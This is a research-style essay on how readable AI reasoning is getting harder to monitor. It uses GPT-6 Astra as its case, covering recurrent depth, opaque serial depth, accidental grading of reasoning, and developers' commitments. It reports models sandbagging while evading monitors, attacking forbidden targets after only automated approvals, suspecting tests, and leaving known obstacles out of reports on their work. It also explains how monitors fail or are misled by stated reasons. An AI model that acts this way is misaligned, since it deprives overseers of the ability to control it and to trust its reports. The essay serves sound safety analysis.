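The largest drops came when OpenAI told the models to underperform on a test and avoid detection. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor reading the reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. On a set of coding tasks, it caught none of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's ordinary monitoring system, which saw the full record, caught only 2.1% of them. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret.

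OpenAI had asked for this behaviour, so the finding is about Astra's ability and doesn't show that Astra underperforms on its own initiative. However, in some cases OpenAI saw Astra, unlike Sol, try to evade a monitor that it knew about but had not been asked to evade.

Monitors that saw the full record did much better when the misbehaviour left visible traces. A specialised monitor caught nearly all of Astra's attempts to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's own systems. Full-record monitors caught every successful escape from a restricted environment and every attempt to work secretly on maths problems that required long reasoning. OpenAI's production system was less reliable, since Astra sometimes kept it from giving sabotage the highest priority, a rating that would have alerted the security team at once.

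OpenAI infers from the maths results that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside innocent text. A LessWrong essay, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, calls this and several other claims unjustified. The tests give some reason for confidence because they used problems that Astra needed written steps to solve. But they cover only one kind of task and the ways of prompting that OpenAI tried, so they can't rule out the ability.

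### How much Astra can do without writing

The argument that dangerous plans should show up in the reasoning applies only to tasks that a model can't do without written steps. Astra can do many more tasks without them than Sol can. In the system card, the UK AI Security Institute estimates that Astra, without writing any reasoning, has a 50% chance of solving a competition maths problem 30.9 minutes long, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

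Users can't switch off Astra's reasoning in this way, and OpenAI has no plans to let them. But a model that can do a task without writing out the steps may skip them even when it has room to write them, which would explain why Astra's reasoning is so often short or empty. On such tasks, a monitor that reads the whole record is in practice reading only the actions.

Monitoring actions may be enough to catch a model that deletes a database, but it is much less useful for catching one that does poor safety research on purpose, since the result may look the same as an honest failure. OpenAI gives this as a main reason for wanting to read the reasoning too.

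The institute also found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5. People could generally understand it, but more phrases were unclear, and there were early signs that the text became harder to read later in long tasks. Reasoning summaries were often missing, in up to 80% of cases on long simulated cyber tasks, which is a further problem for outsiders who rely on them.

### What the reasoning still shows

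The institute nevertheless learned things from Astra's raw reasoning that it could not have learned from actions alone. In simulated hacking tests, Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects that were not part of its task. In runs selected as more likely to produce this behaviour, its reasoning always considered which targets were allowed, but it often attacked others anyway. It often asked for permission first, and sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies. In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it knew the replies were automated. Without the reasoning, an investigator might have concluded that Astra had misunderstood the rules or believed that a person had agreed.

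The reasoning also included many remarks about whether the environment was a simulation. The institute doesn't yet know how much this suspicion affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly identified the environment as a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world.

In another OpenAI study from November 2026, described by Exame, six models wrote in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test that they suspected they were being evaluated. In the real sessions that OpenAI analysed from Codex, its coding agent, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. These figures include only suspicions that the models wrote down, so the true rates could be higher. But they give a developer reason to think that good behaviour on that test may not carry over to ordinary use.

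OpenAI argues that it could release Astra despite the loss of monitorability because the model behaves better than Sol. One piece of evidence is a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. However, OpenAI says it judged misbehaviour in these tasks from the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, it could receive fewer flags even if its behaviour hadn't improved.

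OpenAI also placed tempting but forbidden targets in very difficult hacking tasks. Sol attacked them in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. This is better evidence of an improvement because it doesn't depend on the reasoning in the same way. But Astra might have behaved well because it suspected a test, and OpenAI checks for that by reading the reasoning too. The loss of monitorability therefore also makes OpenAI's evidence of good behaviour harder to interpret.

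The findings for GPT-6.2 Astra are similar. Its system card, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in the AI newsletter thezvi, reports that it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests and showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. It scored about the same on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz notes that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they had access to both the reasoning and the actions. But he expects that OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning will soon have little value where it matters, if it doesn't already.

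### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

Guan and colleagues found that monitors generally do best when they see everything. But in the UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor, described earlier, adding the full reasoning raised the share of missed violations from 19% to 51%.

The true positive rate, one of the two factors in g-mean², fell from 0.81 to 0.49 when the monitor saw the reasoning. Exame gives no false alarm rate, so the full score is uncertain. But even if the monitor made no false alarms after seeing the reasoning, the score would have fallen unless it had previously flagged more than about 40% of innocent records.

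The monitor in the institute's test may have gone wrong by accepting Astra's stated reasons, though this is only a guess. If an agent writes that a server is part of its task, a monitor may clear an action that it would have flagged without the comment. The milder language that OpenAI noticed on coding tasks could have the same effect. Exame also cites research presented at the ICML conference in which the reasoning exposed problems that a monitor missed when given only the actions.

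A developer can reduce the risk by running one monitor on the actions alone and another on everything, including the reasoning, then investigating whenever either one flags something. In the institute's test, that combination would have missed at most 19% of the violations. Running both monitors would cost more and produce more false alarms than running one, but the developer could use the reasoning without losing warnings based on the actions alone.

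### How much of the decline comes from training against reasoning

Direct penalties on Astra's reasoning probably explain little of the decline. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of the reasoning, and the results fit other causes better. Most of the decline came from short or missing reasoning, and controllability rose together with the ability to work without written steps. A model that relies less on written reasoning has less need to write down anything useful, even if its reasoning is never penalised.

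That evidence comes from the company that trained the model, and a correlation doesn't show which change caused the other. OpenAI also doesn't rule out a small amount of direct grading of the reasoning. But a penalty like the one Baker and colleagues tested teaches a model to hide its intentions, and would not by itself enable Astra to solve much harder maths problems without written reasoning.

Indirect pressure is harder to rule out. OpenAI says it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in Astra's training, and Drori and colleagues showed that such penalties can also affect the reasoning. This could be why Astra tends not to describe its workarounds plainly, although OpenAI has not reported an experiment that would show it.

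In earlier models, reinforcement learning either left controllability low or reduced it, but Astra's rose considerably during this training. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, Mowshowitz suggests that Astra may have read about the monitoring of reasoning in its initial training data, a cause he says OpenAI doesn't consider. That could have contributed, but it wouldn't by itself explain why controllability rose so much during reinforcement learning. Something in that training probably mattered too, perhaps interacting with what the model already knew.

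Inc. Russia's report on the November study attributes the wider loss of transparency to four influences: growing capability, model design choices, training methods, and efforts to save computing power. The report gives no figures for each one's contribution. Growing capability lets a model do more in each pass, and saving computing power favours shorter reasoning. "Training methods" could include penalties on reasoning, but also much else, such as rewards for brevity.

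The mention of design can be consistent with the system card, in which OpenAI says it is quite confident that no change in architecture was specifically responsible for Astra's higher controllability. Controllability is only one part of transparency, and a design that allows more computation before each token could reduce how much a model needs to write without giving it better control over what it writes. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI's models use recurrent depth, which allows this extra computation.

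If growing capability is the main cause, leaving reasoning unpenalised won't stop the decline. Mowshowitz thinks that monitoring would then be unlikely to last another year unless developers find a way to improve it, and might not last six months. That may be too pessimistic, because developers can make models reason for longer, ask them follow-up questions, or train them to reason more informatively, as Anwar and colleagues did with small models. All of these methods have drawbacks, and nobody has shown that they would make Astra's reasoning as informative as Sol's.

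None of this strengthens the case for penalising bad thoughts. Astra's written reasoning still reveals a good deal on tasks that require long reasoning, and a penalty could teach the model to reveal less. When Astra can do a task without writing anything, there is no written reasoning to protect, so a developer has to rely on the model's actions or on tools that read its internal activity.

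## Why competition favours reasoning that is not written down

A developer can end up with less readable reasoning without wanting it. Written reasoning is slow and expensive, so a developer that gets the same answers with less of it can charge less, or sell a stronger model at the same price.

### What written reasoning costs

A model normally writes one token per pass, so a 10,000-token chain of thought takes 10,000 passes in a row. Buying more chips lets a company serve more customers at once, but it does much less to shorten each customer's wait.

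Customers also care about price. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many businesses are complaining about the price of the most advanced models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* describes growing pressure on OpenAI from cheaper models such as DeepSeek V4 and Google's Gemini Flash 3.8. When OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models in November 2026, Altman called them "very token-efficient". According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Anthropic's best models reached similar top scores in most of OpenAI's charts, but OpenAI's models reached any given score at a much lower price. OpenAI chose which charts to show, but a company that competes on such charts benefits from using fewer tokens.

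Text also carries little information from one pass to the next. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most about 17 bits, while the internal state that produces it has thousands of numbers.

Instead of reasoning in writing, a model can do more computation before it writes each token. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, note that leading models have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had six years ago, although developers have increased the amount of reasoning 10,000-fold. In their own tests, greater depth made training 1.6 times as efficient. They project a gain of 3.1 times for models trained with a million times more computing power, but that is a very long extrapolation. Even a gain of 1.6 times would be valuable to a company training a leading model.

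### Looping a 100-layer model twice

Extra layers take up memory because each has its own parameters. Recurrent depth instead reuses the layers a model already has. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times. Information passes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, which gives the model eight layers of computation with the parameters of four. The model then writes a token as usual.

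A 100-layer model can run through all its layers twice for each token. After the first pass, it sends its internal state back to the first layer instead of turning it into a token. The second pass then produces the token, after 200 layer-steps in total. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that such a model might reason nearly as well as one with 200 separate layers while needing less memory, which makes it cheaper to run.

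Each token takes twice as much computation with the loop, so the model saves computation only if it writes fewer than half as many tokens. Suppose the original model needs 1,000 tokens to solve a problem, at 100 layer-steps each, or 100,000 in total. The looped model uses 200 layer-steps per token, so it breaks even at 500 tokens. If it needs only 300, it uses 60,000 layer-steps, 40% fewer than the original, and a monitor has 300 tokens to read instead of 1,000.

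Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, though savings in research models may not carry over to the largest commercial ones. Looping a model thousands of times also has drawbacks. Astral Codex Ten explains that repeating a layer doesn't add knowledge the way a new layer can. More loops also leave less computing power for written tokens. And models learn to reason partly from human writing, which contains no examples of reasoning in internal states.

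Meta's experimental COCONUT design takes latent reasoning further than a short loop. The model feeds its final internal state back in as the next input, in place of a token, so it can take many reasoning steps without writing anything. Kahn writes that a looped model produces no text except its final answer. That describes a model whose reasoning is entirely latent, but Astra still writes a chain of thought.

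### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a readable step, such as a written token. This is a more exact way to compare model designs than counting layers, because engineers can disagree about what counts as a layer.

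The researchers break the computation into simple operations on at most two numbers and count the operations in the longest chain that has to happen in order. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because a machine can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. In principle, the measure uses the shallowest way of computing the same function with a reasonable number of operations. Finding the shallowest way is usually impractical, so the researchers calculate upper bounds, such as 11,662 for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

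Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17).

L is the number of layers, d is the number of values in each token's internal state, and S is the length of the text in tokens. Both logarithms are rounded up. For 100 layers, a d of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Looping the model twice doubles this to 17,200, slightly more than the depth of any open-weight reasoning model the team knows of. If the model instead took 1,000 latent steps before writing anything, its depth would be about 8.6 million.

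Looping a 100-layer model twice allows about as much hidden computation as a 200-layer model, which developers were always free to build. But once a company has a working loop, it can add more passes without adding parameters.

Greater depth can weaken monitoring even if nobody trains on the reasoning. Suppose a harmful plan takes 1,000 layer-steps to work out. A 100-layer model has to write down intermediate results roughly once every 100 steps, and a monitor may catch one of them. If the model loops through its layers twice, it needs to write only half as often, and if it loops ten times, it may not have to write any part of the plan. An outcome reward gives all three models the same score if they reach the same result. In the median function example, a deeper model might work out how to game the three tests within a single pass and immediately write the code.

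The measure depends heavily on which steps count as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, writes many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma model if people can read the intermediate drafts. If they can't, the depth could be about 48 times as great in the worst case, although the model usually needs only 12 to 16 rounds.

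Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if the model first learned to produce it from material people can understand, and the developer has not since added new symbols to the text or used it to represent another kind of data. A company can apply this test before training a model. But the result doesn't change if the company later penalises bad thoughts or the reasoning becomes garbled. Depth therefore measures how much a model could work out between written steps, but not whether those steps are honest.

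### The dispute over Astra

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported on 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth. According to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026), the report also said that Astra would use the technique only to a limited extent and that the model's reasoning should stay legible. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* says The Information reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also discussed the technique.

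Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

Others worried more about what would follow. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said he didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but he feared that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence and destroy the value of monitoring. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

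Pachocki replied on X on 2 September that he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (quoted by Semafor). He said that the computation depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that monitoring was fragile and getting harder, but said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture.

Pachocki's post, which 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026) translated in full, doesn't say whether Astra uses loops. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which comes close to confirming that Astra uses them. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) says that OpenAI disputes The Information's report, but doesn't say which part.

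| Claim | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's | OpenAI's system card | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Astra's computation depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki | Stated by OpenAI, with no published outside check |
| Astra uses recurrent depth, to a limited extent | The Information; OpenAI researchers, according to Kahn | Reported, and apparently acknowledged by OpenAI staff |
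| Recurrent depth made Astra harder to monitor | The Information | Plausible but unproven; Pachocki blames other causes for the wider decline |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed the technique | The Information, according to Mynet | Reported only |

Pachocki's figure rules out the enormous increase in depth that fully latent reasoning would bring, but it is weaker evidence about how Astra differs from the models just before it. Sheffield and colleagues think those models may have been no deeper than GPT-4, and perhaps somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. For example, if GPT-4 had a depth equivalent to 120 layers, the previous model 80 and Astra 230, Pachocki's statement would be true, but Astra would be almost three times as deep as its predecessor. Sheffield and colleagues also estimate that ordinary designs take years to double in depth.

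They say the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. In an independent test quoted by Understanding AI, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times better than those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Looping could explain this, but better initial training could also have contributed.

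OpenAI's motive is uncertain too. Obsolete's *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* suggests that the company took this step because it had fallen behind Anthropic. Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, links the decision to OpenAI's hopes of a trillion-dollar share offering. Both are opinion pieces that infer the motive from OpenAI's circumstances. Still, OpenAI could want a cheaper and more capable model without being unusually reckless.

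### Restraint as a repeated game

Pachocki and Kokotajlo both worried about how rivals would respond, and a simple game illustrates the problem. With each new generation of models, two developers each decide whether to keep their designs readable or defect by building a less readable one. If both keep their designs readable, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both defect, each gets 1. These numbers are invented for illustration.

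In a single round, defecting always pays more, whatever the other developer does. In a repeated game, though, each developer can show restraint until it sees the other defect, and then defect in every later round. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer gives the next round compared with the current one. Its total payoffs are

restraint: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

defection: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

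Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that restraint yields at least as much when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means when δ is at least 0.5.

If a defection goes unseen for two rounds, the defector gets 5 twice before the other developer responds:

hidden defection: 5 + 5δ + δ² / (1 − δ).

Restraint now requires 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ², so δ² must be at least 0.5 and δ at least about 0.71.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that the next generation of models will settle the race and make further rounds irrelevant. Its δ is then at most 0.6. A value of 0.6 is enough for restraint if the other developer would notice a defection after one round, but not if it would take two.

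Such a delay is realistic because companies keep their architectures secret. The public learned of Astra's reported design from a news story two days before the model's release, and a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have third parties verify reports of opaque serial depth for a company's most capable models, including internal ones. That would shorten the delay and so lower the δ needed for restraint in the game.

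The model simplifies a good deal. In reality there are more than two developers, and depth is a matter of degree, so they may disagree about what counts as defection. A mistaken report that a rival has defected would end restraint just as a true one would, so Pachocki had reason to worry about confused reporting even if the report was partly right. Even with a high δ, both developers will defect if each expects the other to. The payoffs also leave out harm to anyone other than the developers.

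### Whether competition can favour readable reasoning

The game assumes that a developer gains by making its models' reasoning less readable, but customers, lawsuits or accidents could reduce that gain. If defecting lowered a developer's payoff by 1 in every round, it would get 4 for defecting alone and 0 when both defected. Restraint would then need a δ of only 0.25, or 0.5 if defection went unseen for two rounds. If the reduction were 2, a developer would gain no more from defecting than from restraint.

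Customers want to see a model's reasoning when they need to find out why it went wrong, as the protests over Gemini showed. But they can't easily reward a company for readable raw reasoning if the company shows them only a summary. Developers of open-weight models are better placed to compete on the readability of raw reasoning.

Customers can judge a model's behaviour more directly than its reasoning. According to the newsletter thezvi, most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative, and the model misjudges what users want. Altman promised to make later models nicer to work with, but OpenAI could do that without making the models' reasoning easier to read.

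Liability could encourage or discourage written reasoning. Suppose an agent deletes a client's records. Its reasoning might show that someone had planted a malicious instruction in a file, which would help the developer's defence. It might also include an acknowledgement that the agent had no permission, as the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face often did. A company that expects such damaging evidence has a reason to prefer a model that writes down less of its reasoning, unless courts or regulators treat the lack of readable reasoning as a fault in itself.

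Fear of incidents gives developers a stronger reason to keep reasoning readable. The agents' reasoning helped investigators explain the Hugging Face attack. According to Kahn, OpenAI has since said it is investing heavily in monitoring reasoning in real time. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) puts the computing overhead of monitoring OpenAI's systems at 20%. A company that devotes this much computing to monitoring could lose some of the savings from a more efficient design if that design needs extra checks. Pachocki expects AI progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. If he is right, a developer with readable models may be able to release them sooner than its rivals.

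So far, this fear has not kept reasoning as readable as it was. OpenAI released Astra less than two months after the Hugging Face attack, knowing it was harder to monitor than Sol. The company had probably settled Astra's design before the attack, but it could still have delayed the release. Part of the damage from an incident also falls on others, as it did on Hugging Face, so a developer that counts only its own losses will accept more risk from unreadable reasoning than the people exposed to its models would.

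## How developers' commitments on reasoning have fared

OpenAI has made the most explicit known promise not to train on a model's reasoning. The known lapses, at OpenAI and Anthropic, were accidents that the companies disclosed themselves. The larger loss came with GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning became much less useful to monitors even though OpenAI had apparently kept its promise.

### What OpenAI promised

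In September 2024, OpenAI ruled out training o1's reasoning on policies or user preferences. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), the company presented Baker and colleagues' finding about penalties to a wider audience. It added that reading the chain of thought might be one of the few ways to oversee superhuman models.

By March 2026, OpenAI was describing its practice as an "ongoing commitment" to "not applying optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of frontier reasoning models", in a post on how poorly models control their reasoning. Korbak, who had joined OpenAI after leading the 2025 position paper, was the first of the post's four authors.

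The words "directly" and "frontier" narrow this promise considerably. OpenAI could still put pressure on the reasoning indirectly by grading answers, an effect Drori and colleagues had already demonstrated. It could also train the reasoning of its smaller models. It is unclear whether a reward for shorter reasoning would count as direct pressure, since it acts on the text itself but doesn't single out any thought.

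In the same post, OpenAI made a promise that is easier to check. It said it would publish controllability and monitorability scores in the system cards of future frontier models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It did so for Astra, even though the results were bad. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (April 2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues also released most of the datasets from their tests and the code for computing g-mean². They added a way to filter the intervention tests, which can produce mostly noise on some questions. Other developers can now run much of the same suite on their own models.

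In September 2026, Pachocki wrote more cautiously that OpenAI had "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process". By then the company knew it hadn't always succeeded, because in the spring it had discovered that some of its automated graders could read the reasoning.

Later that month, OpenAI proposed a more specific rule. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) contains guidelines for the safety documentation a company should have before it continues a large reinforcement learning run. One of these guidelines, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This protects against carelessness better than the general commitment does, because it is much easier to check whether a grader's input includes the reasoning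 than whether a grader that read the reasoning took it into account.

OpenAI calls these "initial guidelines" and expects them to change. They cover only reinforcement learning, so they exclude sample reasoning that a developer trains a model to imitate. OpenAI also recommends that graders penalise models for exploiting a test environment, and this penalty can still affect the reasoning indirectly.

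Another guideline could work against the rule on graders. OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds for blocking. The obvious measure is how often the reasoning mentions a test. If a company discards versions of a model that mention it too often, it will tend to keep versions that don't write down their suspicions, including some that still have them. This would be a weak form of the evolutionary pressure that Korbak and colleagues described, with no grader involved.

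### What the rest of the industry has said

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum recommended four norms to the industry. Two concerned "nice"-looking reasoning and model design. The other two asked developers to publish standard tests of monitorability and to treat monitorability as a key safety feature. A developer might, for example, reject a change to its algorithms that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

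The norms are so flexible that it would be hard to show a company had broken one. Two of the four begin with "all else equal", and the Forum says other considerations may override several of its recommendations. For example, it says process supervision, which trains the reasoning steps, might turn out to be the right choice even if it makes monitoring worse. And the preference for designs that need written steps applies only until researchers can learn as much from a network's internal activity.

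The norm on training reasoning has a bigger gap. The Forum asks developers, where appropriate, to avoid training the chain of thought "for purposes other than producing better outputs and actions". But a company that penalises a model for stating plans to cheat usually wants better actions, so the norm, read literally, would permit the penalty. Baker and colleagues tested that same penalty, and the norm would permit it even though the Forum cites their paper as evidence that monitoring is fragile.

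Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, but its recommendations are not promises by any of them. The position paper by Korbak and colleagues also doesn't commit the employers of the researchers who put their names to it.

It is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has made its own promise about training reasoning. Google DeepMind's researchers have developed measures of legibility, coverage and opaque serial depth, which would help an outsider check such a promise but aren't a promise themselves. Anthropic left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning out of its character training, but that decision didn't commit the company to doing the same for its next model.

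The main Chinese developers' position is also unclear. DeepSeek used a safety reward to train R1's reasoning, a practice of the kind the Forum later advised against. But R1 came out a year before the Forum's brief, and DeepSeek isn't known to have promised to avoid such training.

### Graders that could read the reasoning

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some of its models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* is an outside assessment of that disclosure. OpenAI showed Redwood's staff an early draft of the disclosure, answered many of their questions and revised it to address their most important criticisms.

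The graders were language models that read a record of each attempt and scored it, and the scores fed into the reward. By mistake, some graders could see the chain of thought. In the median function example, a grader might read the sentence about returning the expected answers and mark the attempt down, even if asked only to judge the code. Training would then make such admissions rarer.

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used an affected grader in 1.5% of attempts. The mistake also affected GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI found it after building a system to automatically detect training on reasoning and running it on earlier training. In a single sentence, OpenAI had restated its commitment and announced that it would publish its scores, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. When it published that sentence, it had probably already departed from the commitment, presumably without knowing.

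OpenAI concluded that the accident probably had no substantial effects. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores. The models' monitorability, measured with Guan and colleagues' tests, stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found its monitorability unaffected, though it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

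OpenAI also ran experiments to find out how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one applied grading to more samples than the accident had affected in any released model. None involved enough training to change the properties the company examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounds.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Learning of the accident had made the reviewer more worried about the risk of deploying these models, and OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of that extra worry. The rest is about effects that would be too small or too rare for OpenAI's methods to detect.

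To judge whether the reasoning had swayed the graders, OpenAI needed to know how much graders disagree anyway, so it also compared graders that couldn't see the reasoning and had slightly different instructions. The reviewer thinks such graders might plausibly disagree 3% of the time. If so, nobody would notice if access to the reasoning changed the verdict in 1% of cases.

A 1% effect could still matter because developers train leading models for so long. As a rough guess, the reviewer supposes that the whole run for GPT-5.4 Thinking involved ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning changed the verdict in 1% of the affected 1.5%, the calculation is

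10¹³ × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 × 10⁹.

That is 1.5 billion tokens of training in which the content of the reasoning changed the reward. Redwood thinks it plausible that even this scaled-down amount exceeds the training used in almost every study of how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. OpenAI knows the true scale but treats it as commercially sensitive.

The monitorability tests might also miss the change that matters most. If GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader had marked down only those, the model could have learned to stop mentioning it while the rest of its reasoning, and so its test score, stayed the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely but couldn't share their justification. The reviewer estimates about a 3% chance that the accident led the models to suppress misaligned goals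 or other worrying things.

Even in that case, monitors would probably still catch most harmful actions. A model that no longer stated its goal of controlling more servers would still need to work out how to gain control, and the steps would probably appear in its reasoning. But OpenAI would have lost an early sign of the goal. OpenAI might also pass the goal on to new models, because it sometimes trains them on the outputs of older ones.

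How reassuring this is depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. The reviewer finds the company's case very reasonable assuming the undisclosed facts support it, but "absolutely not convincing" assuming OpenAI chose its evidence to persuade. The public evidence counts against the idea that GPT-5.4 learned to hide its intentions in general, but it doesn't show whether the model stopped making a few rare and valuable admissions.

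### Anthropic's larger exposure

Anthropic has also graded reasoning by accident, apparently in a larger share of its training. Redwood Research reports that Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had their reasoning exposed to graders in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. This figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 1.5%, because a grader may see the reasoning and ignore it, and the two companies may have trained their models for very different lengths of time. How much the exposure affected Claude's monitorability is also unclear.

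The reviewer quotes two Redwood researchers who had already responded to Anthropic's mistakes. They were glad the company had reported the problems openly, but warned that errors of this kind could be fatal once models are more dangerous. They also expect such errors to become more common as developers hand more of their work to AI systems. Those systems mainly try to do well in ways that someone might check during training, so they seem likely to overlook a grader that has access to too much.

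The two researchers wrote as though Anthropic had planned to avoid training against the reasoning. If so, the company failed to carry out a plan rather than broke a public promise. OpenAI had made a public promise, so its accident did break a commitment, though not deliberately. Neither company seems to have decided that penalizing the reasoning was worth losing the evidence it provides.

Neither company publishes its training records, so outsiders would have had little chance of discovering either accident, and both companies deserve credit for disclosing them. The lack of similar reports about other developers doesn't show that they avoided the mistake, since they may never have looked for it. OpenAI found its own only after building a tool to search for it.

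### A promise kept while monitoring got worse

In its May review, Redwood Research warned activists and company staff against focusing too much on whether developers train on reasoning. It thought that pressure spreading from graded answers to the reasoning could easily matter more than a small amount of accidental grading of the reasoning itself. It thought the same of training new models on the outputs of earlier ones, whose reasoning might already be less informative for reasons nobody could now trace.

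The decline that OpenAI reported for Astra in September fits this warning, although OpenAI emphasised different causes. Pachocki wrote that the company's ability to rely on monitoring was "progressively diminishing". None of the causes he listed, such as better initial training, requires OpenAI to score the reasoning. If OpenAI's account of Astra's training is right, the company lost much of the benefit its promise was meant to preserve, even though it kept the promise.

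The loss was possible because OpenAI had committed to not scoring its models' reasoning, but not to holding back a model whose reasoning had stopped being useful. The Forum's norms come closer to requiring this, since under them developers should let monitorability guide their decisions. But OpenAI could reasonably say that it had followed the norms, because it measured Astra's monitorability, published the bad scores and weighed them against evidence that the model behaved better than its predecessor.

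*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes how OpenAI now makes these decisions. The company says it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. It says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. But each review covers all the protections together, so a model that is hard to monitor through its reasoning can still pass if its other protections seem strong enough. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that month despite its weaker results on some monitoring tests.

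### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had been pushing for a stronger commitment: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 position paper, which Wang co-wrote.

The fullest account comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, staff at some AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Greenblatt, then at Redwood, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni linked to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki.

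By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, arguing that companies should agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from seeing a model's written reasoning. Balesni said he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he had then shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt. In a letter quoted in Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers describe this as "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments.

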